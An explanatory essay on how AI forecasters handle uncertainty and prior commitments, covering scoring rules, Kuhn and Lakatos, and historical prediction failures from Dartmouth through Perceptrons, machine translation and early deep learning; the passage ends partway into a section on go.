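# How forecasters of AI progress handle uncertainty, prior commitments and paradigm shifts

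## What is an AI forecast, and how can a prior commitment enter it?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Governments use these estimates to plan policy, and investors use them to decide how much to spend on data centres. The most contested estimates concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Forecasters use the word "timeline" for an estimate of when a stated capability will arrive.

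No one forecasts AI progress from evidence alone. A prior commitment is a belief about how AI works or will develop that a forecaster holds before looking at the evidence in question and is slow to give up. Such a belief may well be correct. People who were certain in 2010 that neural networks would succeed had a prior commitment, as did those who were certain they would fail.

### A forecast as a spread of dates

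A forecast that assigns a probability to each date is better than one that names a single year, because a single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. For example, *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

| Period | Probability that AGI arrives in it | Running total |
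|---|---|---|
| up to 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 50% |
| 2035–2045 | 25% | 75% |
| after 2045, or never | 25% | 100% |

The median is the year in which the running total reaches 50%, here 2034. We can also use the table to estimate the probability for dates the essay leaves out. The third 25% of probability covers eleven years, six of which will have passed by the end of 2040. If that 25% is spread evenly over the eleven years, the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 is 50% + 25% × 6/11, or about 64%.

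Readers often confuse a forecast's median with its most likely single year (the mode). In this forecast, the first 25% of the probability falls within a few years and the third 25% is spread over eleven, so the most likely years come well before the median of 2034. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, places an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, in 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and the team kept 2027 partly because it was still his modal year.

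### Where forecasts come from

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the main methods for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of their text, and the researchers checked and revised it.) The methods, briefly:

- Expert surveys ask AI researchers for probabilities or dates, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) did with 2,778 of them.
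- Tournaments and prediction platforms, such as Metaculus and Manifold, pool the probabilities of many forecasters and reward accuracy with scores or money.
- Models based on computation estimate how much computing an advanced system would need, for instance by comparison with the human brain, and calculate when developers will have it.
- Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve, such as the growth in the length of task that an AI system can finish by itself.
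- Scenarios follow one path in detail; in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of that scenario's authors, explains that his team saw no good existing attempt to play events all the way through.

Sarma and colleagues find that forecast dates have moved earlier across surveys, markets and computation models, and they treat agreement among independent methods as stronger evidence than any single method. This seems only partly right, because the methods share inputs. Survey respondents and prediction-market traders can see the same published trend lines, and some models incorporate them.

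All of these methods draw on two kinds of reasoning. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as what current systems fail at, what would fix those failures, and how long the fixes might take. The outside view sets those details aside and considers how often similar cases turned out a given way. *My AI Opinions* uses both. It bases its timeline to AGI mainly on the inside view, looking at the remaining weaknesses of AI systems and how fast they seem to be shrinking. To estimate the further delay before AI does half of knowledge-work jobs, it starts from the roughly 20 years that personal computers took to spread through workplaces, then shortens that figure because AI has so far spread faster.

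### Settling and scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only after it is resolved, meaning that a rule fixed in advance settles whether the event happened. Without such a rule, people end up arguing about what the words mean instead of about the future. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI for this prediction, so nobody can grade it a year later. Lee contrasts it with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In Lee's summary, the panel defines AGI as AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, and its median date is 2050. Without a definition for the 2027 prediction, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap is disagreement about AI and how much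 is about what counts as AGI.

For questions that resolve, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives an event 10%, another gives it 60%, and it happens, the first scores 0.81 and the second scores 0.16.

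- The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.
- The second scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16.

If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for a forecaster who knows nothing.

Squaring the error removes any reward for exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Stating 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which is worse. The expected score is always lowest when forecasters state the probability they believe.

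The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and with natural logarithms the two forecasters in the example get about −2.30 and −0.51. The log score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does, because a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that, for example, about 70% of the events they put at 70% occur. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, and a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration is harder to measure for AGI because the main question, when it will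 arrive, has never resolved. The practical solution is to split a timeline into predictions with dates. The 25% by 2027 in *My AI Opinions* can be scored at the end of 2027, though one score would be very little evidence of the author's calibration.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster can be unsure about a quantity in a model. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when developers could afford the computation to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain as one point of reference. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. Modest changes in such figures can shift the forecast by decades. A forecaster can express this sort of uncertainty fairly easily by putting a range on the quantity, running the model many times and reporting the spread of results.

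Uncertainty about which model is right is harder to handle, because varying the numbers inside a model doesn't test whether the model fits the world. Every run of Cotra's model, for example, assumes that brain-like amounts of computation would produce brain-like abilities. The spread of dates from one model is therefore too narrow if the forecaster reports it as their whole uncertainty. *My AI Opinions* keeps some probability for dates after 2045 because of "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". This is a crude adjustment, but it allows for errors that the trend argument cannot account for.

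The meaning of the question can also be uncertain. The AI Impacts surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says that HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and tells participants to "Think feasibility, not adoption." In 2023 the organisers asked some participants about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports that the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable.

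The 69-year gap is strange, given that occupations consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later date also requires economic deployment, but the survey's published summary uses the word "automatable", which refers to what machines could do, not what employers adopt. Their own report is also inconsistent about HLMI. In one place it describes HLMI as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as systems that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar.

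### Paradigms and hard cores

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the physicist turned historian Thomas Kuhn supplied much of the vocabulary that philosophers of science use for beliefs that shape what people count as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses of his word "paradigm". Broadly, it means everything a research community shares: theories, instruments, techniques and values. Narrowly, it means a model achievement, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions, that later researchers imitate. They use it to find new puzzles, to solve them and to judge the solutions. In AI, then, a paradigm is the shared methods, model achievements and standards by which researchers decide what counts as progress.

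Kuhn held that most research is "normal science", which means solving puzzles within the paradigm. When researchers get a result that doesn't fit (an anomaly), they ignore it or explain it away if they can, rather than treating it as a refutation. They lose confidence in the paradigm only when especially troublesome anomalies pile up, and a crisis follows. If a rival then replaces the old paradigm, that is a scientific revolution, or paradigm shift. The obvious example in AI is the replacement of hand-written rules by learning from data. Kuhn also held that no rule compels the choice between paradigms, because there is no agreed way to weigh the puzzles one side has solved against those the other has solved. His account fits AI only loosely, since AI is partly engineering and a working product can end some disputes, though not a dispute about whether the product shows intelligence.

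Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher in London, studied how people hold on to a theory when its predictions fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that his unit of study was the research programme, a series of theories with a common hard core of central claims. The core predicts little by itself. For example, an astronomer can't use Newton's laws to predict tonight's sky without adding the positions and masses of the planets. Lakatos called such auxiliary assumptions a protective belt. When a prediction fails, it follows only that something in the core or the belt is false, so researchers keep the core and change the belt.

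Lakatos thought this was often reasonable. Copernicus's theory that the earth circles the sun implied that nearby stars should appear to shift over the year. The shift was real, but for almost three centuries instruments were too weak to detect it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions predict something new and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise.

The same logic applies to forecasts. Suppose someone's core belief is that current methods, given enough computing power, lead to AGI. If a predicted date passes without AGI, they can keep that belief by assuming that investment grew too slowly. If a system passes a test that a sceptic with the opposite core belief expected it to fail, the sceptic can reply that the questions had leaked into its training data. Such leaks do happen, so the reply is not necessarily an excuse. In either case, one should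 ask which outcomes the revised view now rules out.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has changed the dates and supporting assumptions in its forecasts while keeping its core expectation of an intelligence explosion. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now assumed smaller speedups to AI research before that point. In November 2026 the group published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Keeping the expectation through both changes does not alone count against it, because the group moved the dates earlier as well as later, and only later dates would postpone a test.

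### Where the commitment gets in

A prior commitment can enter a forecast through the choice of comparison cases. Someone forecasting how fast AI will spread could look at the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption, or at ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues report both cases. The outside view, which forecasts from such cases, is less neutral than it looks because the forecaster must first decide what AI resembles, and that decision usually comes from a belief about what AI is.

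A prior commitment can similarly enter through the choice of measure, where Kuhn's point about standards applies directly. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Forecasters who relied on the programmers' reports would draw the opposite conclusion from those who relied on measured times. Measures can also change within a single forecast. The AI Futures model originally relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The forecasters used it to estimate how much effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) automating coding would need. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds evidence from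 revenue and from uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up its users' work.

A forecaster with several models must also decide how much weight to give each. Suppose one model gives AGI an 80% chance by 2035 and another gives it 10%. Equal weights produce a forecast of 45%. Giving the first model 90% of the weight produces 73%, and giving it 10% produces 17%, with no change to either model. Forecasters rarely have a track record for setting the weights, so a hard-core belief about whether current methods suffice can decide the result almost by itself.

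Finally, a prior commitment can enter through the definition of success. Someone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to do paid work will write a question about jobs, while someone who thinks it requires a body will write one that involves robots. Either definition is defensible if it is set in advance, but it becomes a problem if people change it afterwards, whether an enthusiast loosens it to claim a correct forecast or a sceptic tightens it to deny one.

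Bayes' rule states how new evidence should change a belief once these choices are in place. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equals its probability beforehand, times the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. With H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given":

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

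A commitment most obviously enters through the prior, P(H). If P(H) is exactly zero, P(H | E) is also zero, whatever the evidence. A commitment can also enter through P(E | H), because a forecaster's view of how AI works determines which results they find surprising. Two people can therefore watch the same system and draw different conclusions from it.

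## How did fixed paradigms mislead AI forecasts before deep learning?

From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, most AI researchers worked in the symbolic paradigm. They wrote programs that represent facts as symbols and manipulate them by explicit rules, as in algebra. A smaller group built neural networks, in which many simple units pass signals to one another and the network learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, describe the symbolic school as treating intelligence as problem solving and using logic, and the neural network school as relying on learning and statistics. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, overtook the symbolic approach in the 2010s.

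People often describe five cases from before deep learning as examples of enthusiasts or sceptics being blinded by their commitments. That explanation fits some of the cases much better than others.

### Dartmouth and the ten-year predictions

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College, in a document that gave artificial intelligence its name. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Ten researchers would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The four expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems by the end of the summer.

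Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine this proposal as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They judge it very wrong, but think it would have looked like the most reliable forecast available in 1955. The proposers had designed computers and programming methods, so they had direct experience of what machines could do. They also divided the problem into parts and acknowledged several difficulties, such as the inefficiency of exhaustive search.

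Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the proposers implicitly took an outside view. The proposers had often solved hard problems by building a simple model and then improving it, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers could already do calculations that previously only highly skilled people could do, so nobody had a strong reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be harder. This reasoning was mistaken because what people find easy is often hard for a computer, and the reverse. Researchers later named this pattern Moravec's paradox.

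"Very wrong" seems slightly harsh, given the proposal's wording. A significant advance on one problem is a modest goal, and by 1957 a program called the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems chosen from *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work of logic. The proposers were wrong about how much work remained, though they never gave a figure for it.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote the Logic Theorist with J. C. Shaw, made four forecasts for the next ten years that are easier to check. Simon presented them in a banquet speech on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In the same speech, he said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create".

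| By November 1967, a computer (or computer programs) would | What happened |
|---|---|
| be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | No program did so by 1967; in 1996 one proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra |
| write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Nobody had agreed which critics, or how many |
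| supply the form of most theories in psychology | Most psychological theories never took this form |

Newell had been far more careful two years earlier. In a 1955 survey of the difficulties of chess, quoted in Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he thought his proposed mechanisms were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. Some early successes followed. A program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a reduced board in 1956, and then came the Logic Theorist. By 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power those programs still lacked. In October 1960 their own chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

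Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that need "grind" (hard work and resources) from problems that need "insight" (ideas nobody has had yet). Forecasters can often estimate grind fairly well, but they have little basis for predicting when an insight will come. Newell and Simon believed that people solve problems by searching through possibilities with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and that programs already did the same thing on a smaller scale. This commitment led them to treat the rest of intelligence as grind.

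This commitment explains part of the error on chess. Simon expected good heuristics to make most of the search unnecessary. The IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts his chess programs, which searched selectively, as humans do, with later and stronger ones that relied on massive computing power. Simon was therefore wrong about the method as well as the date. The first error helps explain the second, because someone who thinks heuristics can replace computing power won't expect to have to wait for faster computers.

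But opponents of symbolic AI weren't much better at predicting when a computer would beat the best human chess player. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 couldn't agree whether this would ever happen, only thirteen years before it did.

Newell changed his research more than his basic belief. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how, after the early programs, he focused more and more on what kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind. He kept looking for that theory in computer simulation.

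### Dreyfus against rule-based AI

The RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon had done some of this work, also funded the best-known early criticism of it. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Hubert Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant through his brother Stuart, who worked there. Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy, which had also produced early successes but then failed for centuries.

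Dreyfus looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that most of them had rapid early success followed by unexpected difficulty. He also checked claims about what programs had achieved. The leading cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, for example, had praised a geometry program for discovering a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles and that the proof dated from about AD 300. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the program, had predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they still weren't doing so in 1965.

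Dreyfus's explanation starts from how people play chess. In one transcript, a player notices that a rook is undefended and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculation "counting out". A computer could count out, but he saw no sign that human players find the promising part of the board by unconsciously counting out very fast. He thought that people rely on background awareness, a sense of what is essential, and a tolerance for ambiguity, and that step-by-step programs lacked all three. He then sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on such abilities.

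| Activity | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal | noughts and crosses, checkers, some logic proofs | Programmable, and the only field of unqualified success |
| Complex formal | chess, go, harder mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent |
| Non-formal | ordinary language, riddles, recognising varied patterns | Out of reach |

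Much of what Dreyfus said was right about the programs of his time and of the next two decades. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and credit him with being right for the right reasons, especially about ambiguity in language. In 1965 there was little outward reason to believe him, because he had no particular expertise in AI, contradicted the people who did, and was rude about them. Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, drafted a long reply. The contents list in The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* includes a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had concealed difficulties.

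Dreyfus was wrong to infer a limit on computers from the flaws of existing programs. He wrote that "the areas of intelligent activity are discontinuous and that the boundary is near". He argued from chess, where a program evaluating a position must determine whether a piece is in danger. That depends on who is ahead, which checks are possible and who has the initiative, but some of those things can't be defined without knowing which pieces are in danger. A program must therefore either use crude definitions and play badly, or use circular ones. Dreyfus concluded that the limits of heuristic chess programs would at some point be a matter of principle.

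Two years later Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, entered a human tournament. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* rates it at 1400 and Communications of the ACM at around 1600, and both compare it to a good high-school player. Dreyfus played it in 1967 and lost. *MacHack Attack*, a popular history, says he claimed that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. This probably distorts his report of the 1960 game, in which a ten-year-old did beat a program. But his written claims about what programs could do in principle were also flawed.

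Crude definitions were enough when a program could search deeply. Suppose a player has about 35 legal moves in each position. Looking eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering 35⁸ lines of play, or more than two trillion. But a program that always examines the best moves first can discard lines that cannot affect its choice and examine only about 2 × 35⁴, or three million. Real programs fall short of this ideal but still examine far fewer lines than a full search would. Dreyfus had noticed that programs without clever heuristics did as well as or better than programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two. He didn't expect this to carry over to good chess, because he thought the number of possibilities would grow too fast.

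Dreyfus's larger mistake was to conclude that machines with the human abilities he described would have to be "non-digital automata", which could be built only in the long run. An ordinary digital computer can simulate a neural network, which recognises patterns without anyone writing the rules for doing so. By May 2024, Wollowski (2024) judged in a set of lecture slides, *Alchemy and AI*, that neural networks outperformed people in three of Dreyfus's four fields. Dreyfus had rejected the symbolic paradigm but kept one of its assumptions, that programming a digital computer to do something intelligent means spelling out how to do it.

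### What *Perceptrons* proved

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network. It looks at an image through many small detectors, each of which reports 1 if it finds its feature and 0 if it does not. The perceptron multiplies each report by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. With φ for the detectors, α for their weights, θ for the threshold and X for the image, the answer is "yes" when:

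α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

The perceptron learns by changing its weights after a mistake. The detectors stay fixed, so only one layer of the machine learns.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) asked what perceptrons can compute with any choice of weights. They proved that no perceptron whose detectors each see only a small region can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Their proof uses a long figure in two pieces, with ends too far apart for any detector to see both. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both produces a figure in two pieces again. The perceptron's score is the weighted total of its detectors' outputs minus the threshold, and a positive score means "one piece".

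- The original figure is in two pieces, so its score must be zero or less. Call it −c.
- Changing the left end joins the pieces, so it must raise the score by some amount a that is greater than c.
- Changing the right end must likewise raise it by some amount b that is greater than c.
- Since no detector sees both ends, changing both raises the score by exactly a + b. The new score is a + b − c, which is greater than c and therefore positive.

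Whatever its weights, the perceptron classifies a figure in two pieces as one piece. Minsky and Papert prove a similar result for detectors that each use a limited number of points, however far apart. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, each detector would need to use many hundreds of points to tell whether a figure is in one piece, but three points per detector are enough to tell whether it is convex, with no dents or holes.

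These theorems are correct, but they apply to machines with restricted detectors and one layer of adjustable weights, and don't show what a network can do if its inner layers also learn. Minsky and Papert reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" when they considered many-layered machines, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. But they called it "an important research problem" to confirm or reject this judgment, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such machines.

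Many readers took the book to show that progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran (1996) calls this the official interpretation in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a method that calculates how much each inner connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. This gave researchers a practical way to train the layers that the theorems did not cover.

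Minsky and Papert's error came more from a prior commitment about learning than from their mathematics. They held that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", so a large, loosely organised network not designed for its task seemed hopeless. They also reported that existing machines did well on simple problems, got rapidly worse on harder ones, and usually gained little from greater size. This described the single-layer machines of the 1960s reasonably well, but it was badly wrong as a guess about all neural networks. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls their "sterile" remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is unfair, because they labelled the remark as intuition and asked others to test it.

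Historians dispute whether *Perceptrons* caused the collapse in funding for neural networks. Papert (1988) mocks the popular version as a fairy tale about two sister sciences born of cybernetics, in which symbolic AI jealously turns on neural networks to get money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Olazaran attributes the official interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own system for allocating resources. On this account, the book mattered partly because it was useful to a powerful rival group.

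Other evidence suggests that the decline had already begun. Minsky and Papert describe perhaps a hundred groups whose results had been "generally disappointing". They were hardly neutral, but a field with strong results would have been harder to close down with theorems about a simplified machine. Olazaran's approach can't settle how much the technical problems mattered, because it excludes one of the candidate explanations before the historical work begins. His earlier thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), takes it as a principle that technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and cannot be the cause of that ending.

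### Translation and speech

Machine translation gave Dreyfus his clearest example of early success followed by failure. Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries that replaced words one at a time. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who had worked on the problem, recalled that many of his colleagues then thought a working system was "just around the corner". He explained that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. Dreyfus reports that five US government agencies spent about $16 million on this research over ten years, and that the problem of choosing the right translation of a word from its context remained unsolved.

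Bar-Hillel also collected other people's failed predictions. One, from 1957, was that within two years a machine would be able to read a whole printed page at a glance. He relayed a five-year estimate that he considered more sober, but it also proved wrong.

In 1964 the agencies asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the field. John Pierce, an engineer and research director at Bell Labs, led the committee. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, the committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and had no prospect of producing useful results soon. It recommended research in linguistics and better tools for human translators. American funding for machine translation then fell sharply. The committee's forecast was largely correct for the next ten years.

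Pierce was less successful with speech. In *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he argued that people recognise speech by using what they know about the language and the subject. He concluded that a machine that could take dictation from anyone would need intelligence and linguistic knowledge comparable to a native speaker's. He compared the appeal of the research to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea or going to the moon.

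From 1972 Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed a method that avoided Pierce's requirement. The program chooses the word sequence W that is most probable given the recorded sound A. By Bayes' rule, P(W | A) is proportional to P(A | W) × P(W), since the probability of the sound is the same for every candidate. The programmers estimate P(A | W), how likely the words are to produce that sound, from recordings. They estimate P(W), how likely anyone is to say those words, from large amounts of text. If "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" fit a recording equally well but the first is a thousand times more common in text, the program chooses the first without using any information about what either phrase means.

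In the late 1980s, IBM researchers applied the same formula to translation. They used Canadian parliamentary proceedings, which exist in both English and French, to estimate how often a word in one language corresponds to a word in the other. Companies sold continuous dictation software by the late 1990s, and statistical translation was widely available online in the 2000s.

Pierce was wrong largely because he was committed to the assumption that a machine must recognise speech the way people do. The statistical alternative was not new, since the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that translation might resemble code-breaking, and Pierce knew Shannon's information theory well. But a good forecaster in 1969 might still have expected progress to take a long time, because statistical methods needed computers and collections of digital text that didn't yet exist.

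### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Symbolic researchers learned from the failure of their general problem solvers. In the 1960s and 1970s, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford argued that a program's power comes mostly from the subject knowledge built into it. They interviewed specialists and built programs, called expert systems, that stored what the specialists knew as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". From 1980, an expert system called XCON checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and selected the right components. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

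The new commitment was that more rules, and faster machines for processing them, would extend this success to language, vision and common sense. Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project on that basis in 1982. Its engineers planned to spend ten years building parallel computers designed to draw logical inferences. The project's targets for applications included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would be 90% accurate, leaving people to correct the rest. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might come to dominate computing, and the American and British governments expanded their own programmes.

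The engineers built working parallel machines but did not achieve their ambitions for translation, conversation and image understanding, and few customers wanted the computers when the main project ended in 1992. Expert systems lost their appeal in the same period. Each new subject required long interviews with specialists, the rules became hard to maintain as they accumulated, and the programs failed badly on cases just outside their subject.

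The project's machines failed commercially largely because ordinary computers became faster and cheaper so quickly that there was little reason to buy specialised ones. A better paradigm would not necessarily have prevented that. But the applications failed even though the hardware worked, which suggests that the commitment to logical rules was at fault. The project alarmed foreign observers because Japan had recently overtaken Western producers of cars and memory chips. Many of them treated AI as the next such industry, although nobody yet knew how to build the product.

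### How far the lesson holds

People remember these cases because they failed in interesting ways, and a collection of famous failures can't show that commitment causes failure. Suppose 100 forecasters have strong commitments, 100 don't, and 80 in each group turn out to be wrong. A historian looking for committed forecasters who failed will find 80, even though commitment made no difference. To measure its effect, we would also need the committed forecasters who were right and the uncommitted ones who were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues chose their five cases for being famous, so their study doesn't supply that comparison either, though it helps that they included some forecasts that did well.

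Less famous forecasts sometimes succeeded. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. The bet had a definite date, a clear test and money at stake. Without the ten-year limit he would eventually have lost, since a computer beat him in 1989.

Hindsight also distorts how people judge these past forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people tend to believe past events were inevitable, and even misremember their own predictions as correct. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge Dreyfus by what he wrote in 1965 and disregard his later statement that he had never called AI achievements impossible.

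Weak hardware partly explains several errors. The IBM 701, which one of the Dartmouth proposers had helped to design, had nine kilobytes of memory. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected human-like intelligence from such computers was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Weak hardware also limited neural networks. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong essay, argues that engineers could have built special circuits for training networks decades earlier, but at unaffordable cost. If so, even a funding agency fully convinced of the promise of neural networks in 1970 would have had to wait for much of what they later achieved.

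Hardware isn't a complete excuse, though, because a forecaster's commitments can determine how much attention they pay to it. Simon discounted computing power because he trusted heuristics. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, had the opposite commitment. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he assumed that computing power would keep growing exponentially and made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them, allowing two extra years. The volunteers rated about 42% true or weakly true, which the researchers consider impressive for specific predictions ten years ahead. Kurzweil's belief in the trend therefore served him fairly well, but he judged his own results poorly. Investigations he commissioned himself gave much higher scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

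Other errors come from badly framed questions. Nobody can say exactly when Simon's prediction about music came true. Minsky and Papert never gave a date, and critics have treated their remark about a research direction as a forecast.

The neural-network researchers who kept going are the best evidence against a simple rule that forecasters should avoid commitments. Olazaran writes that the losers of a scientific controversy can either accept the winners' position or keep working in relative isolation and hope to reopen the question. Some neural-network researchers kept working through the 1970s, with little money or prestige, and reopened the controversy in the late 1980s. They were right about the method, but their side had been no better than Simon at predicting dates. In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to develop into a machine that could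 walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its own existence.

The success of neural network researchers is also a selected case, since many researchers have spent decades on approaches that failed, and few people write histories of them. In 1975, supporters of neural networks would have been hard to tell apart from the AI researchers Dreyfus compared to alchemists, who could also point to early results and say that they needed more time.

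A researcher can reasonably spend a career on an idea with a one-in-ten chance of success if the reward would be large enough, and may need to be stubborn to do it well. But a forecaster with the same evidence should put the chance at 10%. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues think the computer scientists of 1965 should have allowed that Dreyfus might be right, without simply taking an abrasive outsider's word for it, and watched to see whether the pattern of success, excitement and stalling continued.

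## What did forecasters get wrong about deep learning and language models?

In 2012 neural-network researchers got the result many of them had waited decades for. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the nearest rival.

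Forecasters then made mistakes in both directions about how far deep learning would go. Sceptics often assumed that a system would never be able to do something because it couldn't do it yet, while enthusiasts often took a high test score to mean that a system was ready for a job.

### Go

Dreyfus had listed go among the activities that digital computers could master only to a small extent, and for decades he looked right. A go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write good rules for judging who was ahead. In May 2014, Crazy Stone, one of the strongest go programs, had just beaten a professional, but with a head start of four stones. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program, told *Wired* that month that beating a top professional without a handicap would take "maybe ten years", though he added that he didn't like making predictions.

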